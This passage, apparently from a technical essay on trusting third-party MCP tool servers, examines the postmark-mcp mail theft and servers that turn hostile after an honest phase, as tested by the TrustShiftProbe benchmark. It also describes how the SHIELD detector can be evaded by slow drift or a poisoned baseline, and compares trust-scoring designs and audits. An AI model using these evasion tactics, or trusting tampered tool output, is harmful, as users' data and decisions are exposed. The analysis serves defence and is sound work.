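With v at one cent and δ at 0.999, this is $0.01/0.001, or $10. If theft is always discovered and ends the business, the operator profits from stealing only if the prize exceeds about $10. A host can therefore encourage honesty by keeping the prize below that amount, for example by giving the server access to a few routine messages instead of the whole mailbox.

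A tool's record is useful here even if it doesn't predict the tool's future behaviour. An operator benefits later from honest calls only because hosts keep using tools that behave well and drop those that don't. If hosts ignored records, the operator would lose its reason to stay honest.

However, the $10 limit depends heavily on how likely the user is to discover a theft. If the user discovers each theft with probability q, the operator risks only that share of its future business, and theft is profitable once the stolen data is worth more than roughly v + qδv/(1 − δ). With a 10% chance of discovery, the limit falls from $10 to about $1. The malicious version of postmark-mcp appeared on 17 September, and Snyk published its warning eight days later, on 25 September. A user who sent 20 messages a day would have sent about 160 in that time. If q is about 1 in 160, theft would be profitable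 once a copied message was worth about seven cents.

An operator with more customers also has more to lose by stealing from one of them. If 300 customers are each worth $10 in future business and would all leave after one discovered theft, that theft puts $3,000 at risk. But one malicious update can steal from all 300 at once, which lowers the risk to $10 per victim. A free tool may earn nothing per call, in which case the operator risks only its reputation. An operator about to close the service has no future business to protect.

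The argument also assumes that the person who controls the server owns the business. In November 2025 a self-spreading worm compromised the package @postman/postman-mcp-server, which is unrelated to postmark-mcp, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025). The worm stole passwords and access tokens, published them on GitHub, and copied itself into other packages that its victims owned. Its author had no honest business to lose, so the real owner's incentives offered no protection. A cap on what an attacker could gain would still have limited the damage.

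### Tests with servers that switch

*TrustShiftProbe*, a benchmark built at Old Dominion University, tests agents whose tool server turns hostile partway through a task. The server returns unaltered results for a set number of calls, then starts to alter or withhold them. The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attack types and four domains: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. The researchers tested six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5 Flash.

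An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer adopted what the hostile server had returned, and as failed if the agent answered correctly or reported the manipulation. The researchers left out runs in which the agent never used the targeted tool after the switch. On average, 69.5% of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 60.2% against GPT-5 to 74.1% against GPT-4.1.

Servers succeeded far more often when they returned false data than when they tried to extract secrets. Reversing the meaning of a result, for example by changing "pass" to "fail", succeeded in 87.9% of runs, and changing the data gradually succeeded in 77.1%. Attempts to make the agent reveal secrets unrelated to its task succeeded in about 9% of runs when the server asked for everything at once, and in about 24% when it collected the information in pieces. The piecemeal attack never worked on GPT-5 but succeeded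 in 54.8% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8.

This fits the earlier finding that models resist commands in tool results more readily than false facts. But two other types of attack on private data succeeded in more than 90% of runs. In these, the server removed the notes that told the agent which data to protect, so the agent could expose the data without obeying a suspicious command.

The 69.5% average success rate also depends on which attacks were included. In one type, the server stops returning useful data. This attack succeeded almost every time because no agent can report data it never received. Without it, the average would be about 66%. All the tasks involve looking things up, so the benchmark doesn't directly test tools that send mail or move money.

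### Whether the honest phase disarmed the agents

The researchers conclude that the honest phase makes the agent less wary, because the same manipulation would be much easier to refuse on a first call. But they report no runs in which the server was hostile from the start, although their framework allows such runs. The 69.5% figure shows that agents accept false data after an honest phase, but without that comparison it can't show whether the honest phase is the cause.

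Other evidence suggests that an attacker may not need a good record, because agents can be very trusting of a tool they have never used. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents with no earlier experience of a search tool adopted 68.0% of its false results. The tasks and most of the models were different, so the similarity to 69.5% may be a coincidence.

A fair test of whether correct results make an agent trust a server more would have the server return the same false result on the first call in one run and after several correct results in another. In a third run, the earlier correct results would come from a different server. A result late in a long task might influence the agent more because of its position in the text, and the third run would separate that effect from trust in the server.

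In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) used a similar control to study trust between teammates. In the game, four agents each solve a puzzle, and the team escapes if one of them submits all four answers correctly. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong submission kills the agent that made it, but if nobody submits, a random agent dies. Three of the agents ran the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with copies of the same models that did not.

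When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models checked much less. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game instead of 4.9, and GPT-5.1 made 0.4 instead of 2.8. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checks only slightly, from 1.9 to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change. So a teammate's good record can make some models less careful, as the Old Dominion researchers claim happens with tools. But this was a game with simple arithmetic, and Chen ran the always-reliable condition only five times per model.

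The game results are inconclusive on whether betrayal does more harm after an honest phase than at the start. Chen also had the scripted teammate fail in two games in a row, either at the start or after three honest games. Four models scored lower when the failures came later and two scored higher, with ten runs per condition. The extra checks that followed the failures also lowered the scores, so the harm from the failures themselves is hard to isolate.

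An honest phase can help an attacker even if it has no effect on the model, because it gets the server past mock calls, a security scan or a user's trial period. MCPoison exploited a similar gap between approval and later use.

### How SHIELD looks for a switch

The same researchers built SHIELD, a defence that sits between the server and the agent and learns from the server's early calls what its results normally look like. It can apply three checks to each later result:

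- A structural check looks for missing information, such as an empty result where earlier ones had content.
- A statistical check compares the result with the baseline from the early calls, including the range of its numbers, its fields and its number of records.
- A language model compares the result with an early example and with the user's request, then judges whether it is clean, suspicious or compromised.

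If a check raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the result and gives the agent an error message instead. The main results use only flags from the structural and statistical checks, so they don't show what the language model's judgement would add.

SHIELD reduced the average attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%, but the benefit varied greatly by domain:

| Domain | Attacks that succeeded without SHIELD | Attacks that succeeded with SHIELD |
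|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Financial analysis | 73.8% | 28.9% |
| Navigation | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Code repositories | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The researchers attribute the weak result for code repositories to the repositories' large outputs, which have many fields. This makes normal behaviour harder to define and gives an attacker more places to hide a change.

SHIELD also did poorly when the server returned real data about the wrong thing, such as one company's figures when the agent had asked about another's. These attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs without SHIELD and 74.0% with it. The returned data is genuine and in the usual format, so it can look normal beside the baseline.

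The 42.7% figure somewhat understates SHIELD's value. If the server stops returning data, SHIELD can detect the problem and stop the agent from making more useless calls, but it can't supply the missing answer, so the benchmark still counts the attack as a success. Excluding that attack type, SHIELD lowers the average attack success rate from about 66% to 36%.

The researchers used their own list of attacks to choose some of the field names that SHIELD's structural check looks for, so SHIELD might do worse against unfamiliar attacks. It also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls, and the agent has to do without any honest results that SHIELD blocks.

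### Clean baselines and slow drift

The longer an attacker's server behaves honestly, the more genuine results a host using SHIELD has for comparison, and the more clearly a sudden change stands out. The delay that gets the server past an initial inspection can therefore help the host catch it later. MCPShield's review of past calls relies on the same principle.

As with MCPShield, a server can remove this advantage by returning false data from the first call, which corrupts the baseline. SHIELD is most exposed because it builds its baseline from the early calls of each session, so an operator could stay honest for weeks and then return false data from the first call of a new session. Keeping baselines between sessions would help, but the host would have to allow for legitimate changes over those weeks.

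Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden jump. Suppose the early results from a price tool mostly lie between 99 and 101, and the host flags anything below 94 or above 106. The host would flag a jump to 115 immediately. But if the true price stays at 100 and the server raises its reported price by 0.1 at each call, the reported price can reach 106 after 60 calls without being flagged.

If the host keeps its original baseline, the error can't grow much beyond 6% unnoticed, but a real rise in the market price to 110 will cause false alarms. If the host updates the baseline with recent results, it will adapt to the real rise but also to the attacker's false prices, so the error can keep growing. Setting a forgetting factor in a trust score involves a similar choice about how much weight to give old evidence and new.

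SHIELD caught some drift and reduced the success rate of those attacks from 77.1% to 40.5%. But the attackers in the benchmark did not adjust their pace to stay within SHIELD's limits. The researchers leave tests of attackers that do so to future work, along with tests of how the length of the honest phase affects the results.

### Checking against a second source

A second source avoids the problem of baselines because the host compares the result with another current answer instead of an old one. The host can also use it to detect when a server has returned genuine figures for the wrong company, and to get data that a hostile server withholds. As with any second tool, the two sources must be independent, which here also means that the same attacker must not control both.

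If a tool takes actions, the second source has to record those actions. A search of the user's mailbox might confirm that a message went out but not reveal a blind copy. Koi and Snyk advised users of postmark-mcp to look for the blind copies in their e-mail logs. A host that routinely compared the mail provider's log with the recipients the user had approved could have discovered the first theft soon afterwards, though too late to recall the message.

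A disagreement between the two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. If the main tool returns false data less often than the second source makes accidental errors, most disagreements will be false alarms, as in the earlier comparison with a model's own answers. One disagreement therefore doesn't justify dropping the tool, but it's a good reason to delay a payment until a third source or the user can settle which is right.

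Checking every call can also be worse than trusting too much. In Chen's game, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking its teammates and had the lowest score in every condition. In the conditions where the scripted teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Gemini's deaths came from nobody submitting an answer and 1% from a wrong answer. The game's penalty for delay is unusually harsh, but an agent that checks every mail search with three other tools would also get little done.

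### Random audits

Checking a random sample of calls takes less work than checking every call, and if the server can't identify which calls the host will check, it can't behave well only on those. Comparing results with a second source afterwards gives the server no sign of which calls will be checked, whereas MCPShield's mock calls are marked, so a server could recognise them.

Like random approval prompts, audits are much better at ending a long series of small thefts than at preventing one large one. If the host audits one call in 20 and each audit reliably detects harm, a server that steals repeatedly has about an even chance of being caught within 14 thefts, and a 95% chance within 59.

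If future business is worth $10 to a tool's operator, auditing 5% of calls makes theft unprofitable only when the theft is worth less than about 51 cents. To deter a $5 theft, the host would have to audit about half of all calls. Auditing valuable calls more often makes more sense than using one rate for everything, although an operator whose server can recognise a valuable call may also expect the audit. Audits don't deter an intruder who has no stake in the operator's future business.

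The host also has to decide when a check is worthwhile, and most models seem to do this badly. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with a fallible partner. They stated all the costs and the rules of the partner's behaviour, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. In 32 scenarios it was best not to buy a test of the partner's work, but six of the seven models often bought one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

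In one scenario, six models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests bought across all the models, 61 would have had no value even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception and made the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 scenarios. So a capable model can plan its checks well when it has the relevant probabilities and costs. A host dealing with a stranger's server rarely has this information. In particular, it lacks data on what share of server operators plan to defect and how long they would wait first.

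## Whether a trusted tool should get more permissions

A host has to decide what each tool may do, usually without knowing which operators plan to defect. Suppose a mail server has searched a user's mailbox accurately for a year. If the host's permissions are fixed, it ignores that record and treats the server like one the user connected this morning. If the host widens a tool's permissions as its trust score rises, it uses the record, but it gives the most access to the operators whose tools score highest, whether they earned those scores or faked them.

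Growing permissions also change the operator's incentives. In the earlier example, an operator with future business worth $10 gained from stealing only if the stolen data was worth more than about $10. If each clean call gave the tool access to data worth another 10 cents to the operator, theft would become profitable after about 100 calls, or after about 10 if the chance of discovery were only 10%. A fixed limit on access keeps the value of what the operator could steal from growing.

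### The mismatch between trust and authorization

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue against fixed permissions in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security. They describe a "trust-authorization mismatch", in which a host grants permissions once but an agent's trustworthiness changes with everything it reads. For example, an agent with permission to read mail can summarise meeting notes, but it can also extract password-reset links if hostile text has misled it.

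Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will attempt a forbidden action. The proof is a weaker argument against fixed permissions than they suggest, because a host can refuse a forbidden action without predicting it. The mail example is a stronger argument, because in that case the host has permitted the harmful action.

They propose instead to compare trust with risk before each action. Trust, T, is the product of five ratings between 0 and 1, for the origin of the agent's data, the model's certainty, the consistency of its reasoning, the origin of the tool and the safety of what the tool returns. A signed program or a service from a known provider gets a high rating for tool origin, and an unverified third-party extension gets a low one. Risk, R, is the largest of three ratings, for the confidentiality of the data,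 the difficulty of undoing the action and how far its effects could spread. The host allows the action if T/R is high enough, asks the user if the ratio is somewhat lower, and refuses if it is lower still.

A tool's origin alone can determine whether the user sees a prompt. Suppose forwarding an invoice has a risk of 0.6, all the trust ratings except the tool's origin are 1, and the thresholds are 1.0 and 1.2, values that Shi and colleagues use as examples. With an origin rating of 0.9, the ratio of trust to risk is 1.5 and the agent sends the invoice without asking. With 0.7, the ratio is about 1.17 and the host asks the user. With 0.5, it is about 0.83 and the host refuses.

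In the formula, T can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 1.2, no amount of trust lets an action with a risk above 0.83 run unattended. But the ratings are hard to obtain. In Shi and colleagues' main case study, an agent on a phone tapped the screen at inhuman speed to buy tickets, and the apps froze users' accounts. Shi and colleagues rated the agent's plan at 0.2 and got a ratio of 0.2, low enough to block it. They chose those numbers after the incident, so the case illustrates the formula without testing it.

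### A trust score for tools in telecom networks

In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), who work at the telecom company Ericsson, propose a design that scores tools on their behavior. It is intended for mobile networks in which one supplier's agents use another supplier's tools, such as a program that recommends antenna settings.

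Each tool starts with 100 points, and its score at any time is

S = 100 − Σ wᵢpᵢ,

with a minimum of 0. Each penalty pᵢ runs from 0 to 100, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The penalties cover recommendations that depart from approved settings, access outside the tool's declared scope, worse network performance after the tool's changes, inconsistent recommendations, and other anomalies. The score determines the tool's state, along with some waiting periods:

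| State | Default condition for entering it | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Arrival; lasts at least seven days | May be allowed to make changes, under closer monitoring |
| Trusted | Few anomalies while learning, or recovery to 80 points with 14 clean days | Everything within its scope |
| Monitored | Score below 70 | The same, under closer monitoring |
| Restricted | Score below 50, after 24 hours in Monitored | Read only |
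| Revoked | Score below 20, after four hours in Restricted | Nothing |

Sharma and colleagues let a tool move by at most one state per event, however far its score has fallen, to keep a brief disturbance, such as a performance dip during planned maintenance, from shutting down a tool the network needs. Staff must approve any recovery from Restricted or Revoked, although they can let Restricted tools recover automatically after a policy change.

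The one-step rule delays the response to a grave violation. If a trusted tool's score drops to 10 at once, the tool still takes at least 28 hours to reach Revoked. For the first 24 hours, it can do everything it could do before. A mail server that handles 20 calls a day would handle about 20 more. In the last four hours it could still read, which is enough to copy a mailbox.

A single violation may not lead to closer monitoring, which begins only when a tool's score falls below 70. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, access outside the declared scope lowers a tool's score from 100 to 85, and the tool remains Trusted. The largest default weight is 0.3, which deducts 30 points, and penalties with the same cause and target count only once, at the highest value. One act against one target can therefore lower a score of 100 to no less than 70.

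New tools get no such delay, because a critical violation during the learning period leads to immediate revocation. A tool with a good record therefore has more time to do harm, which is what an operator planning to defect later would want. The network's staff can override the delays by raising the thresholds, but the new thresholds apply to every tool under the same policy.

The design notifies other suppliers of every state change so they can react faster. In one example, an agent stops using a tool as soon as it is notified that the tool is Monitored. In a simulation with 30 tools and three suppliers, faults affected an average of 3.01 services before containment, compared with 3.82 when each supplier kept its own private scores and 7.71 with no scores. These figures rest on assumed notification delays, and they measure the benefit of sharing news rather than of changing trust in steps.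 Sharma and colleagues have not compared their states with a simpler set, and they exclude deliberate manipulation of scores. Gradual steps may suit a phone network, where most faults are unintentional and losing a tool interrupts service, but they are a poor fit for a stranger's mail server.

### A controller that looks for the weakest score

Nipu and colleagues address what they call the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. In the research they cite, agents that trusted one another more completed more tasks, but they also exposed more information and went further beyond their authority. A controller that grants permissions based on a single score for cooperative behaviour is also vulnerable, because a compromised agent can keep cooperating.

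Nipu and colleagues therefore keep five scores for each agent. They cover whether its claims are reliable, whether it cooperates, whether it keeps to its role, whether it is accountable to others and whether it follows the system's rules. A low score pulls down the scores that depend on it. If Tₗ is the score for one kind of trust and Tₖ the score for an earlier kind on which it depends, the effective score is

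T̃ₗ = Tₗ × ∏ (1 − Cₗₖ(1 − Tₖ)),

where the product covers all earlier kinds k, and Cₗₖ, between 0 and 1, measures how strong the dependence is. An agent whose claims are right only 30% of the time ends up with a score of about 0.13 for reliability. If its cooperation score is 0.8 and depends fully on reliability, the effective cooperation score is 0.8 × 0.13, or about 0.10.

The controller then combines the five effective scores into

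Φ = (Σ αₗT̃ₗᵖ)^(1/p),

where the weights αₗ add up to 1 and p is negative, so that low scores count most. With equal weights and p = −6, the value used in the experiment, Φ can never be more than about 1.31 times the lowest effective score. The weights shift over time towards the kinds of failure that have recently done the most harm. The controller grants a capability, such as writing to a file, only if Φ reaches that capability's threshold and certain individual scores reach thresholds of their own. It repeats the calculation at every step and withdraws the capability as soon as a condition fails.

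The experiment simulated the scores of one agent and involved no language model. For 80 steps, the agent was reliable about 90% of the time on every measure. Then the reliability of its claims dropped to 30%, while the agent still cooperated 93% of the time. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew the high-risk capability after 3.1 steps on average. A controller that tracked only cooperation would never have withdrawn it.

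That speed is probably due largely to the settings. Under the published update rule, the agent's reliability score would be about 0.75 after 80 steps, and three steps at the lower reliability would reduce it only to about 0.68. Such a small drop could push Φ below the 0.55 threshold only if Φ was already close to it, at roughly 0.6. An honest agent could then also lose its permissions after two or three chance failures. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often such mistakes occur.

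The design also concerns agents rather than tools, although Nipu and colleagues suggest that MCP hosts could apply it through short-lived permissions. It assumes that each kind of trust has a check that is at least partly informative. In the simulation, the compromised agent's claims visibly got worse. The results from postmark-mcp showed no sign of the theft, so a host that received only those results would have had no basis for lowering any of the five scores.

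### Criteria, scores and states

Company networks posed a similar problem before LLM agents did. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published by the US standards agency NIST, shifts protection from the network's boundary to individual resources such as services and accounts. According to SecurityWeek, the "trust algorithm" that decides on each request can be criteria-based or score-based. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for that resource, whereas a score-based one adds up weighted evidence and grants access above a threshold.

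A weighted sum is risky for third-party tools because strong evidence of one kind can make up for a failure of another. Suppose a host gives a tool's record a weight of 0.6 and an unchanged definition a weight of 0.4, and requires a total of at least 0.55 to grant more permissions. A tool with a perfect record scores 0.6 and passes even if its definition has changed. A host that required an unchanged definition would refuse to grant the permissions.

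NIST also distinguishes algorithms that evaluate each request alone from those that also use recent activity. Evaluating requests alone is faster but can miss an attack that stays within a user's allowed role. An algorithm that keeps some history is more likely to detect stolen credentials if the thief's requests form an unusual pattern.

Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents combines criteria with a trust score, which ranges from 0 to 1,000 in the version announced in April (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft's guide *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers*, the score belongs to the agent that calls a tool, not to the tool. A new agent starts at 500, gains 10 points for each success and loses 20 for each failure. In the guide's example, most tools require 300 points, writing files requires 800, and agents cannot run system commands at any score.

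If each change applies in full to the overall score, 30 successes in a row take a new agent from 500 to 800. The agent doesn't have to be very reliable to reach 800, because its score rises on average whenever it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. An agent that fails a quarter of its calls gains an average of 2.5 points per call and would reach 800 after about 120 calls. Successes with a search tool count as much as any others, so an agent can earn the score required to write files without ever writing one. Microsoft also includes trust decay, which lowers an agent's score when it goes without positive signals, but an active agent can easily avoid this.

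The toolkit's other checks make this less dangerous. An agent can write files only if it has the required score and a separate file-writing capability, which the score cannot provide. The toolkit also compares each tool's definition with a stored fingerprint, and it can require human approval for sensitive tools regardless of the agent's score. Microsoft's guide explains how to set this up but gives no evidence that its point values separate safe agents from unsafe ones.

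In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a software layer that controls what agents do. Instead of using a trust score, it would place each agent in one of a few states, such as normal, restricted, quarantined or reviewed. Definite signals would trigger each change of state, including repeated refusals, a failed integrity check or data with an unexpected confidentiality label. An operator can understand and audit these states more easily than what they call "opaque trust scores". The paper describes the architecture but reports no test of it.

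States don't remove the problem if a score still determines them, as the telecom design shows. The trigger matters more. Users know what to look into when they learn that a tool's definition changed at 09:14, but not when its score drops from 71 points to 69. Definite triggers also work for rare, serious events, which barely move a score. They are less useful for judging competence, because a search tool may never set one off, whether it misses one message in 20 or one in five. A host therefore has reason to keep scores for how often a tool is right and states for signs that its operator means harm.

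### A rule that combines need and trust

The following rule is a synthesis of these designs and of least privilege, and no published study seems to have tested it. Let N be the set of operations that the present task needs, and A the set that the tool's record and state allow. The host grants

access = N ∩ A,

which means only the operations in both sets. Trust can withhold something that the task needs, but it can never add anything beyond the task. An operator who fakes a perfect record gains no more than an honest one would have had for the same job.

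Trust mainly affects how closely the host checks a tool. A good record for searches can spare the user a second search or a prompt, but it does not give the tool access to other parts of the mailbox. Irreversible actions and other events that require a person's involvement still require it, whatever the tool's trust score.

An agent that has to find the accountant's invoice and forward it to a colleague needs to search for the accountant's messages, open the one with the invoice and send a single message to the colleague, but it doesn't need the delete tool.

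| Moment | What trust allows | What the host grants for this task |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Searching and reading, with checks; sending if the user approves | Search and read the accountant's mail; send to the colleague after approval |
| After 50 clean searches | Routine searches without a second check; sending if the user approves | The same operations, with fewer checks on searches |
| Changed definition | Nothing until the user approves the new version | Nothing, then the same as at first use |
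| Confirmed violation | Nothing | Nothing |

At first use, the host has no record of the search tool, so it might compare the results with the user's own mail program. After 50 clean searches, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 6%. Skipping the comparison is then reasonable as long as the harm from a bad search is less than about 16 times the benefit of a good one. This record doesn't justify more trust in the send tool, because all 50 calls were searches. If the user's next request is only to find a message, the host withholds the send tool.

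When a tool's definition changes, the host stops using the whole server and keeps the new text out of the model's context, since one tool's description can influence calls to another. After the user approves the change, the host starts a new record for the affected tool.

Finally, suppose the mail provider's log shows that the server sent a blind copy of the invoice to a stranger. The host withdraws the server's credential immediately and tells the user. A score alone would fall only slightly and still count as good under all three scoring methods. After 50 clean calls and this one violation, the Beta score with γ = 0.98 and ω = 3 would be 0.90. The telecom score would be 85 out of 100 if the violation deducted 15 points, and Microsoft's points, applied to a tool, would give 980 out of 1,000.

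The rule has the same weaknesses as its parts. Somebody has to work out N, and a list that is too short blocks legitimate work. The host can enforce the resulting limit only where it controls access, so a credential that opens the whole mailbox defeats the limit, however few tools the model can call. An operator can also wait for a task that needs a confidential file, and the rule will then allow access to it unless the user refuses.

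### An experiment to compare the rule with fixed permissions

Fixed permissions that match each task grant what the task needs (N) without considering trust in the tool (A). The rule that combines N and A can never grant more than that, so an agent using it cannot complete more tasks when both systems work from the same list of permissions. Adding trust is therefore worthwhile only if the access it withholds prevents enough harm to make up for the lost tasks and extra prompts.

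An experiment could run the same e-mail tasks under three systems: fixed permissions for each task, permissions that grow with a score, and the combined rule. The first and third would use identical lists of what each task needs, so any difference between their results would come from trust. The test should include servers that are accurate, error-prone, or honest but often updated, as well as servers that attack immediately or turn malicious after 10, 50 or 200 calls. The attackers should know the rules and be free to choose when to attack.

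The researchers would count completed tasks, requests for user approval, honest servers wrongly cut off and the value of the data stolen. Real people should answer the approval requests, because a simulated user who refuses every harmful call would make the combined rule look far too good. The researchers would need about 430 attacked runs per system to detect a fall in successful attacks from 10% to 5% by the usual statistical standards. These runs should preferably use many different servers instead of repeating a few.

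The combined rule should do best against servers that attack early or change their definitions, because A is smaller than N in those cases. Against late defectors it may do no better than fixed permissions, and it could do worse if a good record has led the host to drop checks that would have caught the theft. If the gains are small even against early attackers, a host would do better to keep fixed permissions for each task and use trust scores only to choose between tools.
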